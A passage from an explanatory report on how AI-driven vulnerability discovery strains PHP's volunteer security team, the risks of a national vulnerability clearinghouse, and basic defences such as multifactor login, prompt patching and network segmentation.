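PHP also runs inside equipment that few owners think of as computers. Sanabria mentions a 12-year-old home router, network storage and some of Cisco's own appliances, and recommends patching websites first. The other devices are low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the network.

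Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026), also called *Shields up*, warns that people who use products that manufacturers no longer support will be especially vulnerable. Agents can find new flaws in these products, but without patches from the manufacturer, owners have no good way to fix them, so faster discovery helps only attackers. Cisco gains when customers replace old equipment, but the warning is sound.

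AI has made reports of flaws much easier to write, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software lack the time to check them all. Ruling out a bad report takes as long as confirming a real one. Daubois reports that between July and mid-October PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Only about one in eight of these reports and advisories led to a published vulnerability, and the team still had a backlog.

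Some of the other reports were useful for making PHP sturdier, and Scherzer joined the team to do that work. But the appointment was short-term and grant-funded, according to Barron (2026) in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*. PHP has a foundation, sponsors and access to restricted models. Most volunteer projects have less, so large numbers of accurate reports could be almost as hard for them to handle as false ones.

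### Coordination and basic precautions

Governments want to help organise this work. The American initiatives that Wenger discussed with Mayer Brown include a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and a scheme called Project Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse could be useful if it matched duplicate reports before they reached maintainers. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause to PHP on the same day, and somebody had to recognise the overlap. Official catalogues are also slow. Daubois notes that GitHub, where many projects keep their code, takes weeks to review some security notices, which can delay projects that rely on it for catalogue numbers.

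But a clearinghouse would also hold details of many unpatched flaws in one place. PHP's leak exposed two flaws whose fixes were almost ready, whereas a leak from a national clearinghouse could expose hundreds that nobody had begun to fix. The clearinghouse would need strict limits on who can see which details. Unless it came with money for maintainers, the reports would be better sorted, but the same tired people would still have to handle them.

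Cisco still advises organisations to put multifactor login, network segmentation and prompt patching first. Wenger also stressed the basics in July, saying that accounts should have only the access they need and that organisations should focus on patching faster instead of worrying about a science-fiction AI takeover.

These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, though each stops something different. Multifactor login makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does nothing against PHP2Shell, which needs no password. Installing the patch promptly would have closed that hole on most supported servers. Dividing the network helps when the patch comes too late or not at all. If the school district's website can't connect to the system that holds pupils' records, an intruder who takes over the website still has to find another way to reach the records.
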